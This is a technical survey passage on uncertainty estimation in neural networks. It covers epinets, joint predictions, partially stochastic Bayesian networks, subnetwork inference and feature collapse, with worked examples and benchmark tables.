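Laplace approximations and the Bayesian adapter methods all start from a probability distribution over some of a network's weights. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, argue that nobody needs such a distribution for its own sake. In their view, good decisions depend on the quality of joint predictions, which assign probabilities to the labels of several inputs together. A network can learn to make these predictions if it receives a random number alongside its input. Their epinet is a small network added to a large pretrained one. They report that it makes better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using less computation than two networks.

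### One drawing, two joint predictions

Suppose a classifier predicts that a random person shown a drawing would call it a rabbit or a duck, with probability 0.5 each. The drawing may be ambiguous, so that half of all people see a rabbit and more data would not change the prediction. Or everyone may see the same animal, and the classifier has had too little training data to tell which. The probabilities for one person's label are the same in both cases, but the probabilities for the pair of labels given by two people are different.

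| Labels from two people | Ambiguous drawing | Too little data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each person says "rabbit" with probability 0.5 in both columns. The first person's answer gives no information about the second's if the drawing is ambiguous, but determines it if the classifier only lacks data. The disagreement measure from section 1 also separates these cases, giving 0 bits for the ambiguous drawing and 1 bit for the lack of data. Joint predictions can express more than this measure because they also cover different inputs. For example, a model might be uncertain which animal each of two similar drawings shows, but assign a high probability to both showing the same one.

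An ordinary network makes a separate prediction for each input. Multiplying these predictions treats the labels as independent, which is right only for the ambiguous drawing. Osband and colleagues therefore define an epistemic neural network as one with a second input, the epistemic index z, which the user draws at random from a fixed distribution P_Z. Its joint prediction for τ inputs is

P(y₁,…,y_τ) = ∫ P_Z(dz) ∏ₜ softmax(f(xₜ, z))[yₜ]

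Every input in the product shares the same z, which links the labels. If f does not vary with z, the formula reduces to multiplying separate predictions. If a positive z gives "rabbit" with certainty and a negative z gives "duck", the formula produces the right-hand column. A deep ensemble also fits the definition, with z as the index of the ensemble member.

The corresponding score is joint log-loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the whole combination of correct labels. If both people say "rabbit", the joint log-loss is ln 4, or 1.39, for the left-hand column and 0.69 for the right-hand column.

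### From predictions to decisions

Three theorems support this position. The first states that a model can have the best possible predictions for single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. A version of the proof with two labels works on the drawing. Write +1 for "rabbit" and −1 for "duck", and let a player guess both labels, a₁ and a₂, for a reward of

1 − ((a₁y₁ + a₂y₂)/2)²

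Suppose everyone agrees about the drawing, so y₁ = y₂. Guessing one rabbit and one duck always earns 1, while guessing the same animal twice earns 0. A player who multiplies the two separate predictions of 0.5 calculates an expected reward of 0.5 for all four pairs of guesses. The player has no reason to prefer any pair, and a random choice earns 0.5 on average.

The theorem only requires that such a problem exists, and this one is artificial. With τ labels, the loss from choosing at random is 1/τ, so it falls to 0.1 with ten. A decision that depends on a single label needs only the ordinary prediction. Joint predictions matter when the reward depends on several uncertain labels together, or when the user can obtain some labels before acting.

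According to the second theorem, good joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If P is the correct joint distribution and P̂ the model's, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

√(2 KL(P‖P̂))

This assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the user takes the action with the highest expected reward under P̂, and that the KL term is averaged over the same kinds of inputs the user makes decisions about. A divergence of 0.02 (in natural-log units) limits the loss to 0.2. At 0.5 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. A joint prediction over ten labels reaches a divergence of 0.5 with an average error of only 0.05 per label, so the theorem justifies joint log-loss as a goal but seldom guarantees much about a particular large model.

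The third theorem compares epistemic networks with Bayesian ones. For any base network, an epistemic network can reproduce every distribution over the weights, because z can select the weights. But some epistemic networks can't be reproduced by any distribution over the base network's weights. For example, a linear model wᵀx always outputs 0 at x = 0, so no distribution over w can reproduce an epistemic network that adds a random constant to it. The theorem holds the base network fixed; a distribution over the weights of a slightly larger model, wᵀx + b, could reproduce this example. The theorem also places no limit on how complicated the map from z to the weights may be. It therefore concerns what the two kinds of model can express, not what training will find.

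### A base output plus a random correction

Write μ(x) for the logits of the base network and φ(x) for its features. An epinet e adds a correction that depends on z:

f(x,z) = μ(x) + e(φ(x), z)

During training, a "stop-gradient" treats φ(x) as a constant in the second term, so gradients through that term update the epinet's weights but not the features. Osband and colleagues found that this helped the model perform well on new data more reliably. With a frozen backbone, the stop-gradient makes no difference because the features are already constant.

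The epinet is the sum of a learnable part and a fixed part, e = e_L + e_P. The learnable part is

e_L(φ,z) = m(φ,z)ᵀz

where z is a vector of D Gaussian numbers and m is a small network whose output is a matrix with D rows and one column for each class. With one hidden layer, z has two effects. It shifts the inputs to the hidden units, and it mixes D sets of output weights into one. Each z therefore defines an ordinary small head on the features, and the epinet amounts to an endless supply of nonlinear heads that share one set of trained weights. In practice it is still a distribution over a small part of a larger network, and no value of z changes the backbone.

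The fixed part, called the prior network, has random weights that are never trained, and its output also varies with z. Each training step draws a batch of examples and several values of z, computes the ordinary log-loss for every pair of example and z, adds weight decay, and updates the learnable weights to reduce the total. This loss never rewards variation across z. Every z has to fit the same labels, so without the prior network the easiest solution would be for the learnable part to output zero for all of them. The prior network prevents this by adding random perturbations that the learnable part has to cancel. If it adds 2 to the logit for "duck" at some z, the learnable part learns to subtract about 2 on the training drawings. On features unlike any in training, the learnable part has not learned the right correction, so the perturbation remains and predictions vary with z.

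The table gives the variance across z for a linear epinet trained to convergence on the regression example from section 2, where all 99 observations are at (1,0). The exact variances are 0.01 and 1.

| How the epinet trains | Variance at (1,0) | Variance at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior network | 0 | 0 |
| Prior network, ordinary loss | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Prior network, outputs with noise that depends on z | about 0.01 | 1 |

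The last row is a case of a fourth theorem, that a linear epinet trained this way approaches the exact posterior as D grows. This training method applies the same remedy as the anchored heads of section 3, but with one network instead of many. Without the noise, the epinet still separates familiar from unfamiliar directions but understates the uncertainty at (1,0) by a factor of 100. Osband and colleagues used the ordinary loss for their classification experiments, but they recommend randomly leaving out examples, in a pattern that depends on z, when some inputs have much noisier labels than others.

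Only the epinet depends on z, so the base network runs just once per input, as with random heads. On ImageNet, 1,000 samples of z took less than half as many operations as the total network.

### Joint log-loss on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Osband and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50 networks separately and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. They also trained single ResNets with 50 to 200 layers, froze them, and added an epinet to each. The epinet's learnable part had 50 hidden units and an index of 30 numbers, which works out to about 1.6 million weights on ResNet-50, a sixteenth as many as in the ResNet. They trained it for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the ResNets.

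The epinet made little difference to classification error or ordinary log-loss. But it beat the ensemble of 100 by a wide margin on joint log-loss, while using fewer parameters than two ResNets. It also beat MIMO, dropout and two other published methods. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The significance of this result depends on the test inputs. The labels of randomly chosen photographs are nearly independent, so a joint prediction over a few of them is almost the same as the product of the separate predictions. Detecting a difference would take large batches, and the computation required grows exponentially with batch size. Osband and colleagues instead used dyadic sampling. They took two test images at a time, drew ten inputs from the pair with replacement, and scored the joint prediction for all ten. A typical batch has about five copies of each image.

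All copies of an image have the same label in this test, so a model can lower its joint log-loss by committing to one label per image. Suppose there are ten copies of an image with two possible classes. A network that gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every copy has a joint log-loss of 6.9, calculated by multiplying its predictions. If a random index instead makes the network 99% sure of one class or the other, the joint log-loss falls to 0.8, even though the averaged probability for each copy is still 0.5. Committing to one label would increase the loss if the labels came from ten people who split evenly over the rabbit-or-duck drawing. The committed model's loss would then be 23, while the ordinary network's would still be 6.9.

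ImageNet contains few such cases, because identical images almost always have the same label. A program could draw one label per image from an ordinary network's probabilities and repeat it for every copy. This would reduce the network's joint log-loss to about a fifth without adding any information about which images are unfamiliar. Osband and colleagues concede that a "cheating" model could exploit the repetition. They reran the test with each copy randomly cropped and flipped, and the epinet still performed best by a wide margin. But the copies still always share a label, so a model can still improve its score by treating all uncertainty as a lack of data.

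Two further results fit this reading. Dividing the epinet's logits by a temperature below 1, which makes each sampled prediction more confident, improved joint log-loss most of all. A competing method designed to model label noise also came close to the ensemble of 100 on a score meant to measure missing knowledge. The ImageNet result shows that an epinet produces varied predictions that are consistent for each image, with very little extra computation, but it is weak evidence that the epinet can distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

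Better evidence on that point comes from the Neural Testbed, a set of synthetic two-class problems with several levels of label noise. There too, the epinet's joint predictions beat those of a 100-member ensemble, with a model less than twice the size of one member. However, the data come from random two-layer networks, and the epinet's prior networks are of the same kind, so the prior suits the task unusually well. Osband and colleagues also roughly adjusted the scale of the prior to the amount of data and noise in each problem, which a user with real data would have to estimate.

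### Choosing training examples for BERT

An epinet's variation is more useful if it identifies the examples most worth labelling. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, using BERT, a language model with just over 100 million weights, and the classification tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. At each step the program considered 40 random examples and trained on the four with the highest priority. The priority measures included mutual information (BALD) and the variance of the predicted probabilities across z.

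With either priority, the epinet model used about half the labels, averaged over the tasks, to match ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. This baseline was hard to match because its settings and stopping point were tuned separately for each amount of data. Choosing examples by the entropy of an ordinary BERT's predictions never matched the baseline on MNLI, the largest task, which is to classify whether one sentence follows from another.

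The gain came from the choice of examples. An epinet trained on random examples did not reach the baseline's final accuracy on many tasks, and adding an epinet to the baseline made no noticeable difference on MNLI. With an epinet attached, choosing examples by total entropy also beat the baseline on MNLI, so high variance across z was not the only useful signal. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has no noisy labels, so inputs with high entropy are mostly the ones the model has not yet learned. As on ImageNet, the data contained little of the ambiguity that epinets are supposed to recognise.

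Dropout and ensembles also greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Osband and colleagues prefer the epinet because the other methods take much more computation, which is clearly true of ensembles of whole networks. But they describe all the designs as branching from BERT's final hidden layer, and ten small heads on one BERT would add little computation to a single pass.

This study is now mainly of historical interest, because BERT was already small when the study appeared and a harder set of tests had replaced some of GLUE's easier tasks. Models of this kind are still used for languages with few alternatives. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč, 2025) tests epinets on Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish versions. It combines epinets with clustering, which spreads the chosen examples over different kinds of text,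 and with schedules that change how many examples the model uses in each round.

The epinet contributed little by itself. Averaged over many combinations of methods, models with an epinet improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 2.39% in F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms), and models without one improved by 1.89%. Models with an epinet used 88% of the labels and the others 91%. Part of the difference may arise because models without an epinet could not choose examples by disagreement or variance, so a larger share of their runs used a weaker rule that picks examples far from the centre of each cluster.

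Choosing examples by disagreement raised F1 by 2.32% on average, compared with 2.28% for total entropy. The best Slovak and Icelandic models used entropy, while the best Maltese and Turkish models used disagreement. The largest improvement was in Maltese, from 82.1 to 86.1, but that model also used clustering and a schedule, and the test set had only about 170 texts. Kubík and colleagues averaged three runs of each setting. Their results support active learning as a whole more than they support the epinet.

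### Epinets on models that generate text

Next-token prediction is harder for an epinet because there are so many classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an index of ten numbers, the matrix m(φ,z) would have 320,000 entries. Verma, Tran and colleagues (*Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023) avoided such a large matrix on a frozen Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. Their epinet outputs a vector the size of the model's features, which Llama's own output layer turns into logits.

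This keeps the epinet small, at most 40 million parameters, about 0.6% of the model. But each new z needs its own pass through an output layer with 131 million weights, so about 50 samples take as much arithmetic as another pass through the whole model. The thousand samples used on ImageNet would take the equivalent of about 19 full passes per token. The claim that extra samples need almost no computation therefore holds for classifiers with few classes but not for this design.

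Verma and colleagues wanted to reduce false statements by improving uncertainty estimates, and chose TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as their test. Memory limits restricted training to at most 67,000 tokens, so the largest epinet has roughly 600 parameters per training token. They considered training finished when the loss stabilised below 0.1, which means an average probability of about 0.9 on the correct next token. Ordinary text is much less predictable than that, so an epinet that reaches this loss has probably memorised its training set. In a preliminary test, they showed that an epinet can also fit randomly generated tokens. These experiments show that one can train an epinet on a language model, but fitting such a small sample is little evidence of the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

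More recent work from the DeepMind team behind the epinet uses a larger, newer model for a narrower task. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds an epistemic network with several small nonlinear heads to a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, and uses simulated human choices to estimate uncertainty about which answers people prefer. The network predicts a single reward for each answer, so it avoids the problem of a large vocabulary.

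### Raw inputs and the choice of prior

An epinet that receives only the backbone's features is as vulnerable to feature collapse as any other head. Its uncertainty also depends on how its prior network is designed. In the regression example, the variance at (0,1) equals the prior's variance. Doubling the prior network's output would quadruple that variance, and no training data could show which value was right.

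Tests confirm that the scale of the prior network's output matters. On ImageNet, performance fell quickly when the scale was too large, and on the Neural Testbed, joint predictions got worse when it was either too large or too small. The BERT epinet was less sensitive, and settings close to those for ImageNet worked without much adjustment. The Laplace approximation depends similarly on γ², but γ² is one number, whereas an epinet also requires choosing the prior network's architecture and inputs.

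Developers can address the first part of the objection by giving the epinet the outputs of earlier layers as well as the last, or by adding small networks that process the raw input. Some of the epinets above already do this.

| Epinet | Inputs to the learnable part | Inputs to the prior network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Testbed | Last hidden layer and raw input | Raw input |
| ImageNet | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer and raw image |
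| BERT | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
| Llama-2 | Last hidden layer and one earlier layer | Last hidden layer and one earlier layer |

On ImageNet, the prior network included 30 small convolutional networks with random weights that took the image itself as input. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, the learnable part gives both the same correction, but the random networks produce different outputs because the pixels differ. The predictions for the unfamiliar image can therefore still vary with z, which in principle avoids the problem of feature collapse. However, two familiar images with the same features also differ in their pixels, and the learnable part cannot cancel both perturbations exactly because it has no access to those pixels. Some variation will remain on familiar images however much data there is. The random filters also respond to any difference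 in pixels, whether or not it matters for the label.

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested these same ImageNet epinets, including their raw-image networks, on three sets of unusual images. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool a ResNet-50, ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 training classes, and ImageNet-C contains test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The paper compared the epinets with the plain ResNets and with ensembles of up to 30.

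On ImageNet-A, accuracy stayed below 10% with or without the epinet. The epinet improved calibration somewhat, and its joint log-loss was far better than that of the ensembles. On ImageNet-C, the epinet again did far better on joint log-loss but hardly changed accuracy or ordinary log-loss. Each image in both test sets still has one correct label, and Lu and colleagues used dyadic sampling on ImageNet-A, so joint log-loss rewards commitment there as it did on the ordinary test set.

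ImageNet-O is the most direct test of whether the raw-image networks help, because a model should be least certain about objects it has never been trained on. The epinet did better than the ResNet, and both did better than the ensemble, but none separated the new objects from familiar ones much better than random. On average, the ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the new objects than about the familiar ones, and the epinet was only slightly better.

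This test measured uncertainty by the highest averaged class probability, not by how much predictions varied with z. That variation might have identified the new objects better, as disagreement between the last-layer Laplace heads did in section 2, where the averaged probabilities were also poor. The result therefore shows only that access to the raw image was not enough to make the averaged probabilities cautious.

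Lu and colleagues call epinets "far from the complete solution" and conclude that models need a stronger prior about unfamiliar inputs. They suggest training on altered images or applying similar alterations to the features. Either approach would require the developer to guess how future inputs will differ from the training data. The same requirement limited the heads in section 3 trained to disagree on outside images.

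## Whether a few uncertain weights can represent rival explanations

Every design so far fixes most of the network's weights at a single setting and varies the rest. Critics object that rival explanations of the data may need different backbones, which a few uncertain weights cannot supply. This is too strong as a claim about what is mathematically possible, because Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that n random biases are enough for a network to approximate any continuous distribution over n output numbers. But the theorem relies on strong conditions on the fixed weights, which a backbone frozen before fine-tuning may not meet.

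### One random bias, two explanations

The proof combines two older results. According to the noise outsourcing lemma, any outcome Y that depends partly on an input X and partly on chance has the form

Y = f̃(η, X)

where η is Gaussian noise independent of X and f̃ is a fixed function. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. A network that receives the noise alongside the input can therefore approximate f̃, provided f̃ is continuous, and so reproduce the distribution of Y.

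A random bias can supply the noise. Some units in the first layer pass on the input, another has a random bias z, and the next layer receives both. With ReLU, passing on each input number x takes two units, because max(0, x) loses negative values but max(0, x) − max(0, −x) recovers x.

The same construction can hold rival explanations. Let f_A and f_B be two functions that fit the training data equally well and differ elsewhere. The fixed weights can compute both, along with a switch a(z) that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around z = 0:

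f(z, x) = a(z) f_A(x) + (1 − a(z)) f_B(x)

Each draw of z then selects one explanation for all inputs at once. If z is a standard normal variable and the switch rises between −0.01 and 0.01, fewer than 1% of draws give a blend of the two. A single uncertain number thus represents two complete explanations, however complicated they are.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether making every weight random helps in practice. They used four inference methods on eight datasets and found no systematic benefit. The table gives results for their largest networks, Wide ResNet-28-10s, for which they learned an independent Gaussian for each random weight during training.

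| Random weights | NLL, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| First layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Last block and last layer | 0.168 | 0.834 |

The fully random network does worse than an ordinary one, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Randomness in the last layer alone does not improve on the ordinary network on either dataset, and the best partial version improves NLL by 0.019 and 0.028. A deep ensemble improved NLL by 0.059 and 0.267 in the comparison by Harrison and colleagues in section 2, which used the same type of network. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the partial versions do most of what an ensemble does.

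Better evidence comes from networks small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that samples the true posterior if it runs long enough. On standard tabular datasets, sampling more of the weights improved predictions until performance levelled off. When the test examples came from a gap in the training data, performance rose and then fell as more weights were sampled. On a one-dimensional problem with about 50 observations, sampling only the first hidden layer gave as much uncertainty between clusters of data as sampling every weight, and training was about seven times faster.

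For larger networks, nobody knows what the full average would predict. Sharma and colleagues re-examined HMC samples for a CIFAR-10 network, which other researchers had drawn using 512 specialised processors. Three separate chains of samples agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on less than 60% under some image corruptions. Resampled versions of a single chain agreed on more than 94% of both ordinary and corrupted images, so each chain had probably explored only part of the posterior. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Bayesian principle cannot justify making every weight random while inference is this inaccurate. For the same reason, their own comparisons show that partial methods can match poor approximations to the full average, but not whether they can match the average itself.

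### Choosing which weights stay uncertain

If a few random weights can be enough, someone has to choose them. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, train a network as usual, select a small share of its weights from any layer, and fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to those weights alone. (Daxberger also led the work on last-layer Laplace in section 2.)

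Daxberger and colleagues choose which weights to keep random by minimizing the Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian over all the weights. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is unsuitable because the partial posterior puts all its probability for a fixed weight on one point. For two Gaussians over one weight with the same mean and standard deviations σ and σ′, the squared Wasserstein distance is (σ − σ′)². A weight that keeps its distribution therefore contributes zero, and a weight fixed at its mean contributes σ². If the weights are independent, the total squared distance is the summed variance of the fixed weights, so the best choice is to keep the weights with the largest variances random. The independence assumption is used only to select weights, and the Gaussian fitted afterwards includes their correlations.

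Daxberger and colleagues treated only 42,438 of the 11.2 million weights in a ResNet-18 as uncertain, or 0.38%. The covariance matrix for these weights took up about 7 GB, while one for all the weights would have needed about 500 TB. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this subnetwork had a better log-likelihood than an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption, while a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size did substantially worse. Even with about 1,000 uncertain weights, the method remained competitive with the ensemble. They conclude that a Gaussian around one solution can compete with methods that cover several solutions.

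This conclusion is broader than the evidence. The subnetwork predicts the same classes as the original network, so its entire gain comes from changes in confidence. The ensemble was more accurate. A grid search set the width of the prior, which largely determines how much confidence falls. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required uncertainty over weights.

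When Daxberger and colleagues estimated variances with a simple Laplace approximation, their selection rule picked weights attached to ReLU units that output zero on every training image. Such weights keep the full variance of the prior because the data never constrain them. They switched to an estimate that ignores these weights, since they have little effect on the network's function. But a unit that is inactive on every training image may become active on an unfamiliar one, and the training data don't determine its effect there. The new estimate may therefore discard some of the uncertainty that the method is meant to keep.

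Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of selection on a Wide ResNet-16-4. It did worse than making only the first and last layers random, which slightly outperformed making every layer random. Neither study used a large pretrained model. A subnetwork of 40,000 weights would be 0.0005% of an 8-billion-weight language model, and Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that for modern transformers the manageable share of weights becomes "vanishingly small".

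### What the theorem requires of the fixed weights

The theorem guarantees that some setting of the fixed weights turns noise from the random biases into the desired distribution. The fixed weights contain all the knowledge, so the distribution of the biases need not be learned. This guarantee does not extend to fine-tuning with a frozen backbone, where pretraining has already chosen the fixed weights and fine-tuning learns a distribution over the few that remain.

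The proof also needs a hidden layer that contains the complete input together with the noise, followed by a wide layer with suitable weights. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a layer in which every weight is random can destroy information about the input, so the theorem does not cover the standard fully Bayesian network either. A pretrained backbone can also discard information that its training did not reward. If randomness enters only after the backbone, the network can at best be a universal approximator of functions of the features φ(x), which may not include every function of x.

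Randomness must also enter before the last layer. A Gaussian over the weights of a linear output layer always gives a Gaussian output. As in section 3, a Gaussian wide enough to cover two conflicting values has its highest density between them. An epinet avoids this because its random index passes through nonlinear layers.

The theorem's standard is easier to meet for classifiers. Sharma and colleagues note that an ordinary network can output the class probabilities, after which a single random draw gives the label. A network with no random weights is therefore universal in their sense, even though its disagreement is zero on every input. The construction with f_A and f_B also links the labels of different inputs, which the standard does not require.

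Finally, training has to find the right weights. The switching network above and a network that computes only f_A fit the training data equally well. Ordinary training therefore does not favor learning f_B as well, and weight decay discourages it if the second function requires larger weights. The theorem shows that a small random part could represent both explanations, but the network will learn both only if something else in training favors doing so or the backbone happens to supply them.

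### A cow on a beach

A small example shows what happens without such a backbone. The training set has 99 photographs of cows and camels, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The labels are +1 for cows and −1 for camels. We treat the task as the last-layer regression of section 2, with noise and prior variances both equal to 1.

Backbone A encodes only the animal's shape, as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Backbone B encodes only the background, as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The two backbones produce identical features on the training photographs, so they fit equally well and have the same marginal likelihood. The posterior for the head has mean 0.99 and variance 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01 with either backbone.

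Now show both models a cow on a beach. The head on backbone A predicts 0.99 and the head on backbone B predicts −0.99, each with an epistemic variance of 0.01. Each model is confident, and they contradict each other. Averaging over both backbones with equal weight gives a mean of 0 and a variance of

0.01 + 0.99² = 0.99

A perfect last-layer posterior on either backbone captures only 1% of this variance. More training images of cows on grass and camels on sand would make the problem worse, because the variance of each head would shrink while the two backbones' predictions would still conflict.

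Backbone C encodes both cues, with one feature for shape and one for background. Cows on grass are at (1,1) and camels on sand at (−1,−1), so the data determine the sum of the two head weights but not their difference. A head that uses only shape, with weights near (1,0), fits as well as one that uses only background, with weights near (0,1). The prediction for the cow on a beach, at (1,−1), has mean 0 and variance 2, compared with mean 0.99 and variance 0.01 for a cow on grass. With this backbone, the same method represents both explanations in the last layer.

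A valid calculation therefore supports each side of the dispute. The result depends on whether pretraining kept the cue that was unnecessary for fine-tuning. The number of random weights barely matters here, since the head on backbone C has only two.

### Feature collapse

Backbone A maps a cow on a beach to the same feature as a cow on grass. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′)) for every head h. The heads therefore disagree exactly as much about the unfamiliar beach photograph as about the familiar grass one, where training has made their disagreement small. This is called feature collapse, and Gillis and Spadon stress that making the heads more diverse cannot undo it. The collapse of heads in section 3 is a separate problem, because those heads agreed even when the features differed.

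Collapse can also be partial. For a linear head w, the difference between its outputs on two inputs is at most

‖w‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

so unlike inputs with nearly the same features get nearly the same predictions from any head with moderate weights.

An experiment by Gillis and Spadon isolates the effect of the backbone. They trained 32 linear functions to be nearly orthogonal to each other and to output zero on the features of familiar images, so that a large output marks an image as unfamiliar. On a small convolutional network with 82% accuracy, the method detected photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.223, much worse than guessing. On a Wide ResNet with 94% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.792.

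A low score doesn't prove that the features lack information, though. The method stayed near chance on both backbones for images that resembled the training set. When Gillis and Spadon scored the direction of the outputs instead of their size, the AUROC for these images rose by 0.16 to 0.18 on every backbone they tried, so the features did contain a usable difference that the original score missed.

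Some methods train the backbone to prevent collapse. They try to satisfy

L_low ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L_high ‖x − x′‖

so that distances between features stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs. Limits on the size of the weight matrices keep the upper bound in place, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help with the lower one. Gillis and Trappenberg place methods of this kind among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, despite their low running costs.

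However, the lower bound cannot hold for all images when a network has fewer features than pixels, as image classifiers usually do. The network must then discard some directions in pixel space, with no guarantee that they are unimportant. These methods also require changing how the backbone is trained, which a user who downloads a finished model cannot do.

### Last-layer regression between clusters of data

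The cow example assumes that training produced a backbone with only one cue. Small regression problems show how often training produces similarly limited backbones. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, tested Bayesian last layers on standard datasets and on versions with a gap in the training inputs. A good model should be less certain inside the gap than on either side.

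The table shows NLL for networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. One dataset covers the energy needs of buildings and the other covers ship propulsion. NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Model | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Ships, standard | Ships, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.82 | 6.55 | −5.70 | 61.2 |
| Bayesian last layer on that network's features | 0.71 | 5.89 | −6.65 | 41.7 |
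| Features trained by marginal likelihood | 0.69 | 95.8 | −8.58 | 12,295 |
| The same, with the noise variance also uncertain | 0.54 | 3.87 | −7.96 | 2.29 |

On the standard test sets, every Bayesian version beats the ordinary network. Where there are gaps in the training data, the usual method, ordinary training followed by a Bayesian last layer, fails almost as badly as the ordinary network. Ober and Rasmussen explain that ordinary training does not reward features that are useful for estimating uncertainty away from the data.

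Training the features by marginal likelihood was meant to solve this, but made it much worse. The last two models had errors of about the same size on the ship data, so the difference between 12,295 and 2.29 comes almost entirely from overconfidence. The gap figures vary greatly between data splits, and the largest has a standard error of 7,478. The ranking is still clear on the ship data, and it shows that exact inference over the last layer offers little protection if the model is wrong about its features or noise.

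Ober and Rasmussen are still fairly positive about the method. They found it less prone to this failure than two common approximations over all the weights, and they suggest that exact inference over a few weights can beat approximate inference over many. They also found that good results required extensive tuning, which makes this simple method less appealing.

A model can achieve a good NLL in the gap without recognising the gap if it predicts a larger noise variance everywhere. In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how much epistemic uncertainty changes from familiar regions to the gap. Positive values in the table mean higher uncertainty inside the gap. The first column names the dataset and the input that contains the gap.

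| Dataset and input | Bayesian last layer | Ensemble | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts, Froude number | 24% | 27% | 59% |
| Concrete, cement | −6% | 121% | 56% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | 5% | 163% | 416% |
| Boston housing, rooms | −7% | −6% | −11% |
| Boston housing, lower-status share | −6% | 19% | 29% |
| Boston housing, pupil–teacher ratio | −4% | 40% | 61% |

Last-layer regression is clearly more uncertain inside the gap on only one of the six datasets, compared with five for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The networks and datasets are small, but the comparison supports the sceptics' main claim that separate training runs often recover uncertainty that a single set of features loses.

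Thakur and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective. Features that allow different curves through the gap require larger weights and do not improve the fit to the data, so weight decay discourages them. Without weight decay, useful features appear only by chance. Marginal likelihood can also be increased just by enlarging the features, because multiplying them all by a constant greater than one and dividing the head's weights by it leaves predictions unchanged but makes the head's weights more probable under the prior. Stopping this growth requires a weight penalty, which again discourages the useful features.

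Their remedy, LUNA, trains several temporary heads along with the backbone. All the heads must fit the data, and a penalty discourages any two from responding to the same changes in the input:

∑ cos²(∇ₓfᵢ, ∇ₓfⱼ)

where the sum runs over pairs of heads and ∇ₓf is the gradient of a head's output with respect to the input. In the cow example, a head that uses shape and a head that uses background have perpendicular gradients, so the penalty favours keeping both cues. Afterwards LUNA discards the temporary heads and fits an ordinary Bayesian last layer to the features.

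LUNA raises uncertainty in the gap on the same five datasets where the ensemble does, although the results vary a lot between runs (the 416% figure has a standard deviation of 198). On the concrete data with the superplasticizer gap, LUNA's error inside the gap was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary last-layer method and 7.5 for the ensemble. LUNA shows that a single set of features can support several explanations, but the backbone has to be trained for this.

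### Features that hold both cues

Large pretrained backbones may be more likely than these small networks to retain both cues. Pretraining covers many more objects and settings than a fine-tuning set, and a cue that is redundant for telling cows from camels may be useful for something else. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that they often retain both cues.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers whose training data linked labels to irrelevant cues. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and ordinary classifiers did badly on birds against the unusual background. The researchers kept the trained backbone and fitted a new linear head on a small dataset without the link between bird and background. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy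 rose to about the level of methods that retrain the whole network for this purpose. The backbone had already encoded the birds, but the original head relied too much on the background.

The cow example shows why refitting the head is a good test of the features. With backbone C, whose features include the animal's shape, adding ten labelled photographs of cows on beaches moves the prediction for such a photograph from 0 to 0.95 and reduces its variance from 2 to 0.10. With backbone B, which encodes only the background, the same ten examples barely help, and the prediction stays wrong at −0.81, with a variance of 0.009.

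Thakur and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an artificial curve and got a less favourable result. They trained features on data from outside a gap, froze them, and refitted the last layer on data from inside it. Ordinary features adapted poorly even when there were more of them, while LUNA's adapted well. So successful retraining on bird photographs is evidence about those backbones, but doesn't guarantee that retraining will succeed on a new task.

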